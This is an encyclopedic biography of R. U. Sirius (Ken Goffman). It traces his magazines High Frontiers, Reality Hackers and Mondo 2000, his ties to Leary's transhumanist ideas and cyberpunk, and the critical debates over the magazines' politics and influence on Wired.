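# R. U. Sirius (Ken Goffman): his magazines, books and writing on transhumanism

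## Background and the first magazines: High Frontiers and Reality Hackers, 1984 to 1989

R. U. Sirius is the pen name of Ken Goffman, an American writer and editor born in 1952. He co-founded *Mondo 2000*, a glossy 1990s magazine about computers, drugs and the future, and was its first editor-in-chief. From 2008 he edited the transhumanist *H+ Magazine*. Before these he ran *High Frontiers* and *Reality Hackers*, two small magazines in which he tried to combine the psychedelic politics of the 1960s with new technology.

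A counterculture is a movement that rejects the prevailing customs of its society; here the word mostly means the American counterculture of the 1960s and the movements that grew out of it. Cyberculture is the ideas, art and social life that grew up around personal computers and networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of their bodies and minds.

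The singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people make the future impossible to foresee. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four ways it might come about: computers could "wake up", large networks could wake up together with their users, interfaces could link people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, or biology could improve the human intellect. Superhuman minds would then build better ones, faster each time. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he considered human extinction a possible result.

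### Sirius before 1984

Sirius came to magazines from radical politics. In a memoir essay, *Pariahs Made Me Do It*, he writes that from 1968 to 1971, during and just after high school, he "knew that the revolution had come". The most lasting influence on his style was the Yippies, the Youth International Party, a group of radical pranksters that Abbie Hoffman and others founded in the late 1960s. The Yippies made political points by staging jokes in front of the press, and Sirius's magazines are full of similar jokes.

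He also took the idea of post-scarcity from those years. He uses the term for the belief that technology had already made want and boring labor obsolete. Many people who left the cities in the late 1960s wanted to farm, but Sirius preferred to "let the machines do it", as he told The Tonearm, an online music and culture magazine, in 2024. He credits the idea to the Yippies and the Diggers, an anarchist group that gave away food, and before them to the Dadaists. In their view, scarcity persisted because capitalists needed wage workers and goods that wear out. Sirius now calls the idea "probably very premature" and says it may still be premature. It explains why a man of the far left could look forward to automation. If machines do the work and everyone shares the product, losing a job is liberating. The argument depends on that sharing, which automation alone does not bring about.

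By the mid-1970s he found the radical scene quarrelsome and moralistic, and he turned to artists it despised, including Andy Warhol and Salvador Dalí. Timothy Leary, the former Harvard psychologist who had become the public face of LSD, was the third of his "hip pariahs". Leary had escaped from prison, allied himself with armed revolutionaries in exile, been recaptured, and then, according to rumor, informed on the movement. In 1976 Sirius read a magazine profile of the newly released Leary, who was talking about space colonies and longer lives. The following summer, in a bookstore in Brockport, New York, he found two of Leary's books, *Exo-Psychology* and *Neuropolitics*. Leary's futurism appealed to him partly because the revolution had not arrived, and the books gave his drug experiences and his politics a new context, "one that hadn't yet failed".

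He went to college in his late twenties, at a state university in New York, where he studied English and then creative writing and sang in a band called Party Dogs. "I wasn't a science guy, I wasn't a technology guy," he told The Tonearm. His fiction at the time was futurist and somewhat surrealist.

Sirius dates his publishing project to an LSD trip on the night of John Lennon's murder in 1980. Afterwards he decided to launch what he called the Neopsychedelic Wave, later just neopsychedelia. In *From "Freaks In The Machine"*, a glossary for his unpublished history of the magazines, Sirius describes it as a merger of the generosity, optimism and drugs of the 1960s with the speed and toughness of punk and New Wave. He moved to Berkeley in 1982 intending, as he told VICE in *Mutant Yippies, LSD, and Cyberpunks*, to cause "the total transmutation of everything". The slogan was a joke, but he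 did imagine a humanity free of poverty, unhappy work, national borders, racism, sexual repression and fixed gender categories, which was the program of the 1960s left. He also imagined freedom from biological and neurological limits, which is a transhumanist goal.

### The Leary/Wilson theory

He saw the items on the list as connected by a theory that Leary devised in the mid-1970s and that the novelist and philosopher Robert Anton Wilson extended. Leary proposed that the brain contains eight "circuits", or potentials for intelligence and experience, which open one after another as a person grows up and as the species evolves. In this theory, some circuits stay dormant until humans or posthumans have a use for them.

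In Sirius's summary, the first four circuits cover ordinary life. They deal in turn with approach and avoidance, territory, language and physical dexterity, and socialization. Everyone passes through these four stages, and most people don't go beyond them.

The fifth circuit opens when a civilization is rich enough to give some of its members leisure. Those people can then treat the body and brain, which earlier generations used only to survive, as things to steer and enjoy. Leary assigned a drug to each higher circuit, and the drug for the fifth was marijuana.

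The sixth circuit, which Leary called "neuro-electric", is that of linked and accelerated minds. Communications media and brain technologies would open it permanently, though psychedelic drugs opened it early for a few hours. The seventh lets people control their own biology to alter and enhance themselves, and Leary associated it with high doses of psychedelics. The eighth would give them control over matter at the molecular, atomic and finally quantum level. Only the most powerful drugs, such as DMT, ketamine and LSD in high doses, were supposed to give a glimpse of it.

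Leary summarized the practical side as SMI2LE: space migration, intelligence increase (the I squared) and life extension. One chapter of his *Neuropolitics* (1977) is written as a stock offering for space settlements that cooperatives would finance and build. Daniel Gilbertson opens the book's introduction by claiming that humans are the first species able to consciously affect its own evolution, and concludes from this that *Homo sapiens* will soon be extinct.

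Leary's ideas already contain much of later transhumanism. Two of the three parts of SMI2LE, greater intelligence and longer life, are explicit transhumanist aims. The sixth circuit resembles the hope for brain-computer interfaces, the seventh the hope for genetic self-modification, and the eighth the hope for nanotechnology. Sirius calls Leary's SMI2LE talk of 1976 "the first coherent transhumanist flare of the 20th Century", though he does not argue that it came first. The resemblance is also partly due to hindsight, since Sirius is writing decades later when he explains the sixth circuit by "your basic networked, online, twittered world" and adds "nanotech" to the eighth. He interprets Vinge similarly, defining the singularity in his glossary as the moment when people take superhuman AIs inside themselves. This is close to one of Vinge's four routes to the singularity but leaves out the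 other three, including the one in which machines become conscious without merging with people.

The scheme is speculation and has no standing as psychology. Leary inferred stages of evolution from the effects of drugs and from a story about where history was going, and the eight circuits do not correspond to any structures that brain science has established. The poet Allen Ginsberg objected to its politics, accusing Leary of wanting to leave the planet and its people behind like a broken eggshell, a charge that Sirius repeats. A more recent critic is the musician and philosophy student Aragorn Eloff, who was a devotee of Leary in the early 1990s. His *Leary, Mondo2000, and TESCREAL* traces a line from SMI2LE through Sirius's magazines to the transhumanism of today's technology billionaires, and calls his own youthful belief in large part a "naive fantasy". He thinks such dreams are harmless,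 perhaps even vital, at sixteen, but dangerous in people with the money to act on them.

Sirius thinks most people learned from Leary and Wilson to prefer flexibility to rigidity, play to toil, and pranks to conformity. He does not claim that readers absorbed the circuits. Those preferences also fairly describe the magazine he started.

### High Frontiers

In 1983 Sirius advertised in Bay Area newsweeklies for collaborators. He was not yet sure what the project was, but he wanted people who liked Wilson, Leary and the novelist William Burroughs. The first issue of *High Frontiers* came out on newsprint in 1984, subtitled "The space age newspaper of psychedelics, science, human potential, irreverence and modern art". Leary contributed, as did Bruce Eisner, a writer on psychedelics, and Terence McKenna, who did much to popularize psilocybin mushrooms and DMT in the United States. McKenna also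 paid part of the cost, according to the media scholar Shira Chess, who is writing a book about the magazines with Sirius. In *Mondo 2000*, Chess describes *High Frontiers* as a magazine about the science and culture of hallucinogens.

According to VICE's survey of the first issue, it also contained articles on life extension and early "smart" drugs, comics mocking the Yippies, an advertisement from a "Computer Therapist", and a cover stamp naming it the official psychedelic newspaper of the summer Olympics. In his editorial, Sirius argued for redistributing wealth and conserving the planet, and attacked President Reagan as "Armageddon Man". At the end of the issue, he announced that he was running for president for the Neo-Psychedelic Pop Party.

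Sirius and his partners ran a tiny operation, printing about 2,000 copies and giving most of them away. In his memoir *Ups & Downs With Ecstasy*, which appears alongside Eloff's essay, Sirius describes going to Santa Cruz with a colleague known as Somerset Mau Mau to put copies into bookstores. They spent several days getting high with local authorities on psychedelics. On the last day Sirius lost his temper and got everyone moving, and at the door they met a man offering MDMA.

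The second issue, published in 1985, made the magazine's reputation. Marc Franklin, a trained designer who called himself Lord Nose, had seen the first issue in a head shop and thought it ugly but liked its content. He took over the design. *Are You Hallucinating in DayGlo Pink?* (Chess, 2026) describes the second issue page by page. The issue had 32 pages of heavy paper, each 11 by 17 inches, with fluorescent pink on the covers and centerfold, and subscribers received it in a poster tube. Franklin did the layout by hand and with photocopiers at an all-night copy shop. He and Sirius shared a small Berkeley duplex and paid part of the rent in LSD.

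On the cover was the television host Art Linkletter, who blamed LSD for his daughter's death. Franklin gave him the slogan "Kids do the darnedest drugs!", after Linkletter's own catchphrase, and on his forehead put a three-eared Mickey Mouse holding a tab of acid with the CIA's emblem. The centerfold set Nancy Reagan's head on the body of a Tibetan deity, dancing before what looks like a nuclear explosion. Inside were:

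- an interview with Robert Anton Wilson and a piece on McKenna;
- a story about the spiritual teacher Ram Dass and a great deal of LSD;
- a conversation with the physicist Nick Herbert on Bell's theorem, a result about correlations between distant particles;
- a report on taking LSD together with the drug MDA, by a couple who wrote as Gracie and Zarkov;
- poems, fake tabloid headlines and photographs of a modern dancer.

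Sirius's own contribution was a new political identity, the Yummies, or "Young Upwardly-Mobile Mutants", with a quiz so that readers could find out whether they belonged. He proposed them as a third party to the "Yippie versus Yuppie" debates that Abbie Hoffman and his old Yippie ally Jerry Rubin were then staging. "Mutant" was his usual word for a person already on the way to Leary's posthuman stage. In the editorial he wrote that humanity was accelerating toward a choice between "speciocide or ex-stasis", that is, between killing itself off and leaping out of its present condition. Eight years before Vinge's essay on the singularity, the magazine combined its drugs and jokes with an idea of imminent, all-or-nothing change.

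The issue contained almost nothing about computers. Chess finds no mention in it of the coming digital technology. That may be slightly too strong, since the magazine's later website, MONDO 2000, prints a set of quotations beside its account of the issue, and in them McKenna lists "computer networking" among the steps toward "functional anarchy". Sirius told VICE that merging psychedelics with emerging technology was his idea, and Leary's theory certainly pointed that way, but the technology Sirius wrote about in 1985 was mostly drugs.

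This time most of the 2,000 copies sold. Chess has met many people who first heard of the group through the pink issue, some of whom later took part in the Silicon Valley boom. Gracie has since said that she and Zarkov funded the issue through their purchases of hallucinogens.

Alison Bailey Kennedy, later famous as "Queen Mu", the publisher and chief funder of *Mondo 2000*, had no part in founding *High Frontiers* but worked on it from the second issue. She met Sirius in October 1984 at an archdruid's party, and the 1985 masthead lists her as one of several associate editors. Her first article, written with the German anthropologist Christian Rätsch, was about the nightshade plant datura as an aphrodisiac.

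Morgan Russell came later still. Sirius's obituary of Russell says he arrived from Wisconsin in 1987 for an anniversary of the Summer of Love. Kennedy gave him a copy of the third issue, he read it overnight, and he went looking for the people who had made it. Russell told the same story. Some reference accounts mistakenly list him as co-editor and publisher from 1984, but Anarchivism's *High Frontiers*, an archive's list of the issues, names Sirius alone as the founding editor and publisher.

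### Reality Hackers

By 1988 *High Frontiers* was a success for a homemade magazine. Sirius puts its sales at 18,000 in *The Invention of Reality Hackers* and at 15,000 in *Becoming "Reality Hackers"*, another version of the same passage. Either figure is at least seven times the early print run. He then changed the name, a decision he calls rash and says was his own.

His reason was cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about outsiders and computer networks, and the subculture that took its name. He had read William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and the anthology *Mirrorshades*, whose editor, Bruce Sterling, wrote in the introduction of an alliance between high technology and the pop underground. Sterling listed the genre's themes as the invasion of the body, through implants, prosthetic limbs and genetic alteration, and the invasion of the mind, through brain-computer interfaces, artificial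 intelligence and neurochemistry. Sirius thought this described exactly what his magazine should be about. His reaction makes sense, since the list covers much the same ground as Leary's sixth and seventh circuits, though without Leary's promise of a good outcome.

Sirius also hoped that technology companies would buy advertising, since, as Boing Boing quotes him saying, "acid dealers didn't advertise".

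The phrase "reality hackers" seems to be older than the magazine. Chess credits it to Allan Lundell, a writer who spent time with the group and with Bay Area programmers and declared, "We're not hackers. We're reality hackers." Russell remembered a 1987 event called "Reality Hackers Evening or something". Sirius claims credit only for renaming the magazine, so his account and Chess's can both be true. Sirius defines a hacker as someone who makes a technological system do what it could not do before, or what some powerful owner or law is trying to prevent. A reality hacker treats reality as such a system.

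For the relaunch, Sirius wrote ten points on what reality hackers do, which Boing Boing has reprinted. The first two, which are transhumanist, are to use high technology for "a life beyond limits" and to expand the power and enjoyment of the brain, nervous system and senses. Another is to make big bureaucracy impossible, and two more are to blur the lines between science fiction and reality and between technology and magic. Reality hackers also entertain any notion and use whatever works, put new energy into postmodern culture, study human evolution through anthropology, and spread "mutational memes" through the media. The last point is to replace the nerd with sexy and artful "techno-magicians of both genders". Although the list does not use the word "computer", Sirius was describing a way of life that computers might attract people to. He did not say how any of it would come about.

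The third and fourth issues of *High Frontiers* are dated 1987 and 1988, so the name cannot have changed in 1986, the year given by the reference site History of Information. Anarchivism's *Reality Hackers* lists only two issues under the new title, numbers 5 and 6, from 1988 and 1989. Jude Milhon, a programmer who wrote as "St. Jude", joined Sirius as an editor and brought knowledge of computing that he lacked. The Seattle Times' *Cyber Pioneers*, a 1996 profile of the pair, lists the magazine's contents as virtual reality, fractals, "high-tech pagans", "psychoactive foods" and the musician Brian Eno.

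The name *Reality Hackers* hurt sales. Few people in 1988 knew what a hacker was, and some distributors thought the magazine was about cutting people up and shelved it with the murder mysteries. Chess dates the fall in sales to 1988, but the worst of it came with the sixth issue, in 1989. According to the introductory note to Russell's *Mind Parasites & Screaming Memes* (1989), an editorial from that issue, the magazine had made a deal with a major distributor for 80,000 copies, more than four times its best reported sales. The distributor sent most of them to Piggly Wiggly supermarkets in the Deep South, where only a small fraction sold. Many months later, the same people published their next issue as *Mondo 2000*, with a more cautious printing of 20,000.

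## Mondo 2000 and its books, 1989 to 1998

The first *Mondo 2000* came out in 1989 with the number 7 on its cover because the publishers were still counting from *High Frontiers* and *Reality Hackers* (Boing Boing, *First issue of Mondo 2000*, 2016). According to *The web as exception* (Stevenson, 2013), a thesis on early internet publishing, Sirius and Alison Bailey Kennedy wanted a name that would sell better than *Reality Hackers*. They added "2000" both to copy marketers, who were adding it to product names, and to make fun of them. They put "Mondo" in front because it sounded decadent and would look good on the masthead.

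### The people and the house

Kennedy was the publisher, under the name Queen Mu, and her title on the masthead was "domineditrix". Her inheritance paid for almost everything, according to *Inside ‘Mondo 2000,’ the cyberpunk magazine that gave us a glimpse* (Evans, 2021). She was a former anthropology student and astrologer who had published papers on toad and tarantula venom, and The Seattle Times reports that she would not use a computer. The magazine's contents were about as varied as her interests, and once included a long treatise on whether the singer Jim Morrison took tarantula venom for inspiration.

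Sirius was editor-in-chief. Jude Milhon, known as St. Jude, was an editor and did some of the main interviews. She disliked hippie culture and thought the magazine had too much New Age language. Most readers couldn't follow the alternative, hacker slang and technical terms, so she and her colleagues extended the slang into metaphors that outsiders could use. Bart Nagel, the art director, was a photographer who made surreal collages in Photoshop when few people had tried it. His layouts could be very hard to read, and The Seattle Times thought that was deliberate.

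They worked in Kennedy's large wooden house in the Berkeley hills, where Sirius also lived. Guests at its famous parties included Timothy Leary, William Gibson, the virtual-reality developer Jaron Lanier and John Perry Barlow, who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead. Contributors met their future subjects there, as well as reporters who would later write about the contributors themselves. Sirius told Evans that on most days the house was "pretty much just an office", where people finished things late. He also told her about an afternoon when Barlow arrived with Leary's wife and demanded DMT. A *San Francisco Examiner* reporter who had just finished an interview smoked it with them, then wrote an enthusiastic article.

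Evans says the magazine never found enough advertisers who were comfortable with its drugs and anarchism, while Stevenson says it attracted high-profile advertisers after the first few issues. Both can be right, since advertising could have grown a good deal without replacing Kennedy's money.

### The first issue

Sirius and Kennedy opened the 1989 issue with a manifesto promising "Radical assaults on the limits of biology, gravity and time", a world without artificial scarcity, and bliss as the normal state of waking consciousness. Much of this combines Leary's SMI2LE program with the post-scarcity politics of the Yippies. They declared that "The kids are at the controls" and, in a change from *High Frontiers*, expected computers and the people who grew up with them to bring this future about.

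The main feature introduced cyberpunk to general readers as a cultural movement. It included a conversation between Gibson and Leary, and interviews with the novelists Bruce Sterling, John Shirley, Rudy Rucker and Vernor Vinge. Vinge's essay on the singularity came four years later. In a line that the Mondo 2000 website has reprinted, Leary credited Gibson with "the underlying myth, the core legend, of the next stage of human evolution". He also told Gibson that readers of *Neuromancer* were already living in cyberspace, and Gibson agreed that they were, "in a sense".

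Other people in the issue made fun of the manifesto. Sirius's favorite line in the issue is Shirley's description of someone with a wire in the pleasure center of his brain, who chuckles during his own vivisection and helps by reeling out more intestine. The image shows the drawback of the permanent bliss the editorial had promised. Sterling told Milhon that transcendence was a convention of the genre, "like feedback in rock music", and that people who took it too seriously turned into trolls. The musician Todd Rundgren asked whether virtual reality would just fill the world with more junk.

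Sterling and Shirley also doubted that cyberpunk would last as a movement, though the editors were launching it as one in the same issue. Sterling said that imitators were already selling its imagery, and he saw no point in putting more work into the label. He still saw an opening inside mass culture, now that literary readers were taking up the books without the label. Shirley hoped that writers could live off mass culture while redirecting it, which he called "revolutionary parasitism", but he admitted that it might absorb them instead. The editors took their headlines from these hopes, calling Sterling's interview "Coming in Under the Radar" and Shirley's "Revolutionary Parasitism".

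Sirius explained the mixture to Evans by saying that the magazine combined the idealism of the baby boomers with the irony of the generation after them. He also said that it contained little techno-utopianism after the first few issues, but that the utopianism was "kind of a selling point". That claim is a little self-serving, because the manifesto was his and much of the later coverage was just as excited.

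### Virtual reality, hackers and smart drugs

The second issue, in 1990, was about cyberspace. Barlow wrote that the closest thing he knew to virtual reality was a psychedelic drug, since both made people doubt that reality was fixed. He welcomed this doubt because he blamed much of what was wrong with America on a "pathological need for certainty". Howard Rheingold, a writer on technology, predicted that people would have sex at a distance through computers, and asked what would still be erotic if everyone could look equally beautiful. Sirius told The Tonearm in 2024 that San Francisco had celebrated the technology even though "there wasn't really much actual virtual reality".

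The reporting on hackers dealt more with actual events. In 1991 Sirius and George Gleason wrote about Operation Sundevil, a series of raids on young hackers' homes after part of AT&T's telephone network crashed in January 1990. They made the Secret Service look ridiculous by describing an agent who demanded to know what an answering machine does. They also played down the hackers, writing that the notorious Legion of Doom was a loose alliance of a few young people and that many supposed enemies of the computer industry were executives or shareholders in it.

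The same issue had an interview with Barlow and Mitch Kapor, who had just founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group for computer users. Kapor had earned a fortune from the spreadsheet company Lotus and then left it, unhappy at what it had become. Sirius and his fellow interviewer David Gans pressed him on whether, by leaving, he had turned a large capitalist organism loose to do as it liked. Barlow answered for him that nobody runs such companies, any more than a coral polyp runs a reef. Kapor agreed that organizations have no central controller, though he said he had agonized over his responsibilities. The two men mostly avoided a good question, but a magazine that only wanted to celebrate digital business would not have asked it.

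The magazine was at its weakest on smart drugs, compounds that supposedly improve memory or intelligence. It gave columns to Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who promoted smart drugs, sold "Designer Foods" and regularly advertised in its pages. Stevenson treats this as an example of Sirius's "irresponsible journalism", though it closely resembled the ordinary commercial practice of favoring advertisers. Sirius liked to tell reporters that he would rather watch the cartoon *Ren & Stimpy* on caffeine than enter virtual reality on smart drugs, but they usually quoted something more upbeat. "Even with the technical stuff, we made things up," he told The Seattle Times, explaining that he wanted hippies, punks and bohemians to get technical.

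Sirius arranged a prank for the eighth issue of *Mondo 2000*. The band Negativland had sampled a U2 song on a record titled *U2*, and U2's label had sued, forcing Negativland to withdraw the record and pay $90,000. When a publicist offered Sirius an interview with U2's guitarist, the Edge, he gave the job to two members of Negativland without telling the guitarist who they were. They got him talking about borrowing in art and U2's plans to be subversive before revealing their identities. The Edge expressed regret at how the label had acted, and one of the interviewers asked him for a loan.

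### Fame

In January 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *The New Edge* put *Mondo 2000*'s sales at 50,000 copies, at $5.95 each, after two years and five issues. The editors said that most readers were in their late twenties and worked in communications and information. The Seattle Times wrote in 1996 that circulation had grown from 12,000 to more than 100,000, and Stevenson, using a 1995 newspaper history, dates a peak of 100,000 to 1993. The 100,000 figure may be too high. In February 1993 *Time* reported that the biggest cyberpunk journal, unnamed but presumably *Mondo 2000*, claimed a readership approaching 70,000, and readership normally exceeds sales because people pass copies on.

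*Time* gave this number in its cover story on cyberpunk, *Cyberpunk!* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1993). The magazine takes up only part of the story, though people often describe the whole story as being about it. Elmer-DeWitt gave the magazine much of the credit for pulling cyberpunk's themes together and compared it to *Rolling Stone*'s coverage of rock. He also guessed that no more than a few thousand people in the world called themselves cyberpunks. If so, most of the magazine's readers were spectators. Sirius didn't object to that. When an interviewer asked him in 1993 whether liberation through technology required expensive toys, he replied that reading about them cost $5.95 and was like watching a film.

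Sirius became a minor celebrity. In *An interview with R. U. Sirius*, Wishner (1992) talked with him on Minnesota Public Radio about computers and the counterculture. According to Chess, he also appeared in two episodes of Phil Donahue's television talk show. Sirius tells a story in which Bill Clinton, asked about his Labor Day weekend, says he has been reading *Mondo 2000*. Chess likes the story but has never found evidence for it. In the mid-1990s the magazine's editors appeared on a public-television series about the internet with a sneering model named Malice, who wore a fake neural implant on his head. The words "real cyberpunk" flashed on the screen, according to destinyland in *Wired Looks Back At 'Mondo 2000'*.

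The joke was about cyberpunk, which Barlow considered dead by then. He said it was over once it was on the cover of *Time*.

### Departure and decline

Sirius left the editorship around the start of 1993, and Kennedy succeeded him as editor-in-chief. *Wired* launched at almost the same time, with Sterling on its first cover and advertisements from Apple and AT&T. Its founders, Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, had run magazines before and had a business plan. Stevenson gives *Wired* an estimated circulation of 100,000 by the end of its first year and 300,000 subscriptions by 1996.

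*Mondo 2000* was supposed to be a quarterly, but it had never come out on time and now fell far behind. Sonic Boom's *Mondo 2000 #14 Spring/Summer 1995* criticized the issue for being late but praised its graphics. The next issue took almost two years, and a second Sonic Boom review opened by saying that readers had given the magazine up for dead.

The last issue of Mondo 2000 was number 17. Chess dates the magazine's end to 1997, while Evans, Stevenson and Vice all give 1998. The later date seems more likely because number 14 dates from mid-1995 and a gap of nearly two years followed. That puts number 15 around the beginning of 1997, with two more issues still to come when the magazine was no longer appearing on schedule.

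### Three books

*Mondo 2000: A User's Guide to the New Edge* (1992), by Rucker, Sirius and Queen Mu, is an anthology of the magazine arranged alphabetically from "Aphrodisiacs" to "Zines". "New Edge" was the editors' name for their mix of New Age spirituality and advanced technology. Sirius said they picked the best pieces from past issues, listed the themes, and wrote a few paragraphs for any theme that was missing. Explanatory notes run beside the main text in imitation of hypertext, a layout *Time* borrowed for its cover story. The roughly fifty headings include brain implants, longevity, nanotechnology, robots and artificial life. There is no heading for artificial intelligence or the singularity, so the editors' idea of a transformed future still centered on changing people.

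The book sold well and annoyed reviewers. In *Back to the tedious future*, a review for Toronto's *Globe and Mail*, Smallbridge (1993) called its optimism "maddeningly naïve" and compared it to the 1948 *Popular Mechanics*, which forecast personal atomic gyrocopters. He thought the authors valued information for its own sake and used the broken-up layout to avoid making an argument. Elmer-DeWitt was kinder but doubted many of the claims, including one that a smart drug raised intelligence and slowed aging. He also noticed that the entry on aphrodisiacs mentioned only as an afterthought that some combinations could kill. This was a more serious fault than the poor forecasts, because readers might have tried the combinations.

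*Cyberpunk Handbook: The Real Cyberpunk Fakebook* (1995), by Milhon, Sirius and Nagel, is a satirical guide to becoming a cyberpunk. Random House had proposed it, which Sirius takes as a sign of how big the hype was. The idea resembles a spoof page in the magazine's tenth issue, "R.U. a Cyberpunk?", which showed a contributor, Chris Hudak, in full costume. Sirius says, in remarks reprinted in Aphelis's *R.U. a Cyberpunk* (2012), that hardly anyone in his circle had ever claimed to be a cyberpunk. But at a reading in Virginia, a sixteen-year-old girl came with a pie to throw at him for selling out cyberpunk. She lost her nerve, so he had her throw it after the talk.

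*How to Mutate and Take Over the World*, by Sirius and Milhon, is a novel about a group that resists government censors, told mostly in emails and online transcripts. Its publisher, Ballantine, called it "an exploded post-novel". Sirius and Milhon sent out a detailed plot and recruited 21 writers over the internet, who played parts in the story as in a role-playing game. The book came out in February 1996, on the day the Communications Decency Act, which restricted indecent material online, became law, although some lists date the book to 1997. The Seattle Times was amused by the pair and doubted that the book had much narrative, but it took their politics seriously. Sirius told the paper that censorship might do some good by creating "a very real pool of rebellion", from teenage hackers to "militia maniacs".

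### The dispute over politics

In 1991 the media scholar Vivian Sobchack published the best-known attack on the magazine, an essay in *Artforum* on what she called "New Age Mutant Ninja Hackers". According to Chess (2026), in *Ninja Hackers and Pricey Lettuce*, she complained that the magazine showed more interest in flippantly mutating into something posthuman than in human flesh and a finite earth. Sobchack called it "dangerous stuff". When the Los Angeles Times put this to Sirius, he partly agreed. "Everything we're interested in is profoundly disturbing," he said, and there was a great possibility that people would use the technology for exploitation and greed.

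Sobchack developed the political side of her critique in a longer version for Mark Dery's collection *Flame Wars* (1994), which Stevenson quotes at length. She argued that the magazine promised a global community but had no idea how to achieve it, and discussed access to technology without relating it to economics, race or gender. She described the resulting libertarianism as "neither progressive nor democratic". She thought the magazine's irony made this worse by letting readers who worked for corporate America feel like rebels.

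The magazine did print material that fits her description. Gracie and Zarkov, the couple who had helped pay for *High Frontiers*, wrote in a column that in the fight for freedom "Our weapons are mass market electronics". In the fourth issue Sirius told readers, "Don't come together. Come apart." He urged them to resist the New World Order by refusing to identify with any nation, tribe, race or gender, which would make it hard to organize a union.

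Sirius answered the charge in his 2024 interview with The Tonearm. He said the main people at the magazine all had left-wing backgrounds but kept this "under the radar" because "being political was gauche back then". Gracie, Zarkov and some others wrote openly as libertarians, which let a writer in *Artforum*, whom he does not name, decide that the whole group were "like anarcho-capitalists or something". That phrase is Sirius's paraphrase. In the passages Stevenson quotes, Sobchack uses the word "libertarianism", which is a milder charge than wanting markets to replace the state.

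His account of the staff is believable. The interview with Kapor shows a left-wing suspicion of large companies, and Sirius recalls that by about 1993 he was predicting the end of the middle class and a world divided between the rich and the "organ donors". But in his reply he concedes much of what Sobchack said. She was judging what the magazine printed, and he admits that he and his colleagues mostly kept their politics out of it while the libertarians put theirs in. The stronger claim, that the magazine was apolitical, is wrong, because it argued for free speech, drug use and the rights of accused hackers in issue after issue. It said little about who would own the new technology, which is odd given that its editor had once expected machines to abolish wage labor.

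Stevenson explains the irony differently. He thinks the editors expected mass culture to absorb any underground movement almost at once, as Sterling and Shirley had said in the first issue, and joked about selling out because they saw no position outside the market. This fits the magazine better than Sobchack's idea that the irony covered for bad politics, though it doesn't make the politics any better. Others objected to the selling itself. Educom Review's *Mondo Babes & Wired Boys* (1995) accused so-called alternative publications of protecting the status quo, and The Libertarian Labyrinth's *AKA bookish* describes long online arguments in which cyberpunks attacked both *Mondo 2000* and *Wired* for commercializing them. The editors enjoyed bad reviews. After a *Village Voice* critic wrote that they tossed big words around "like pricey salad", they used such insults in their advertising.

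### Did it shape Wired?

Chess makes the strongest claim, that Sirius and his colleagues are "almost definitely the reason" *Wired* became what it did. She is Sirius's co-author and so not neutral, but others said similar things much earlier. The *SF Weekly* wrote in 1995 that *Wired* had "looked long and hard at Mondo's back issues", paid writers twenty times as much, and quickly took the best of them. A Boing Boing editor who wrote for *Mondo 2000* also remembers many contributors leaving for *Wired*, which paid them and came out on time. Sirius and Milhon both worked for *Wired*, and Milhon was on its second cover. *Wired* later described *Mondo 2000* as many would-be hackers' introduction to the online world.

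The movement of writers from *Mondo 2000* to *Wired* is good evidence of influence, and so are the loud, hard-to-read layouts that The Seattle Times saw in both magazines. How much *Wired* would have differed without that influence is harder to judge. Both magazines drew on Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, which had brought hippies and engineers together in the late 1960s, so some of the resemblance comes from that shared source. *Wired*'s regular schedule, corporate advertising and interest in entrepreneurs did not come from *Mondo 2000*.

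They also made *Wired* important. "The Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's mid-1990s essay attacking Silicon Valley's blend of counterculture and free-market economics, called *Wired* the "monthly bible of the virtual class" and did not mention *Mondo 2000*, which Chess thinks was already irrelevant by then. Sirius told Evans that *Wired* found a larger audience because it kept to one subject and ordinary technology enthusiasts could understand it, whereas in *Mondo 2000* "it was really anything goes".

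## From books and podcasts to H+ Magazine, 1997 to 2010

In the fifteen years between leaving *Mondo 2000* and starting *H+ Magazine*, Sirius worked mainly as a writer. He also edited the magazine *Axcess* in 1998 and the website GettingIt.com from 1999 to 2000, and he wrote columns for Wired News and the *San Francisco Examiner*.

### Books, a campaign and podcasts

Sirius co-wrote *Design for Dying*, Timothy Leary's last book. Leary had made a public project of his own death in 1996, and in the book he urges readers to plan theirs. *Goffman, Ken 1952–*, a biographical reference entry, and Reason's *Nick Gillespie Interviews RU Sirius and Jay Cornell on Transhumanism* both date the book to 1997. Some lists give 1998, probably because they are counting a later edition.

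In 2000 Sirius ran for president of the United States as the candidate of the Revolution Party, which he also chaired. The campaign was partly a prank in the tradition of the Yippies, who had nominated a pig in 1968. Sirius had already announced one candidacy in the first *High Frontiers*. The campaign book, *The Revolution: Quotations from Revolution Party Chairman R. U. Sirius*, takes its title from Mao's little red book. But the party also had a twenty-point platform, which the podcaster Stephen Euin Cobb described as a mixture of libertarianism and liberalism in the notes to his *December 17, 2008 Episode*. At *Mondo 2000*, Sirius and his colleagues had mostly kept the liberalism out of the magazine.

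His most ambitious book of the period is *Counterculture Through the Ages: From Abraham to Acid House* (2004), written with Dan Joy. Goffman and Joy argue that counterculture is a recurring tradition of creative rebellion that predates the 1960s. They present Abraham and Prometheus as two of the original dropouts, and later chapters cover jazz, the Beat writers, punk and cyberculture. They also include John Locke and Thomas Jefferson, whose ideas, they argue, helped give people more freedom to pursue happiness in their own way.

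In a *Washington Post* review, Nick Gillespie called the book "an unabashed defense of Enlightenment ideas about individualism, science and material progress". Gillespie worked for the libertarian magazine *Reason* and had his own reasons to welcome such a defense, but the choice of Prometheus supports his reading. Prometheus stole fire, a technology, and gave it to ordinary people. If rebels and inventors belong to one tradition, a 1960s radical could edit a transhumanist magazine without giving up his earlier politics.

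The thesis fits poorly with rebels who distrusted science and progress, including many of the back-to-the-land hippies of Sirius's youth. A category that includes Abraham, Locke and acid house is also too broad to explain much about any of them. The *Booklist* reviewer saw this lack of theory as a strength and was pleased that the book "steers clear of overtheorizing". Sirius said he had imagined writing to "an intelligent, open-minded, mainstream American person", a very different reader from the one he had in mind for *Mondo 2000*.

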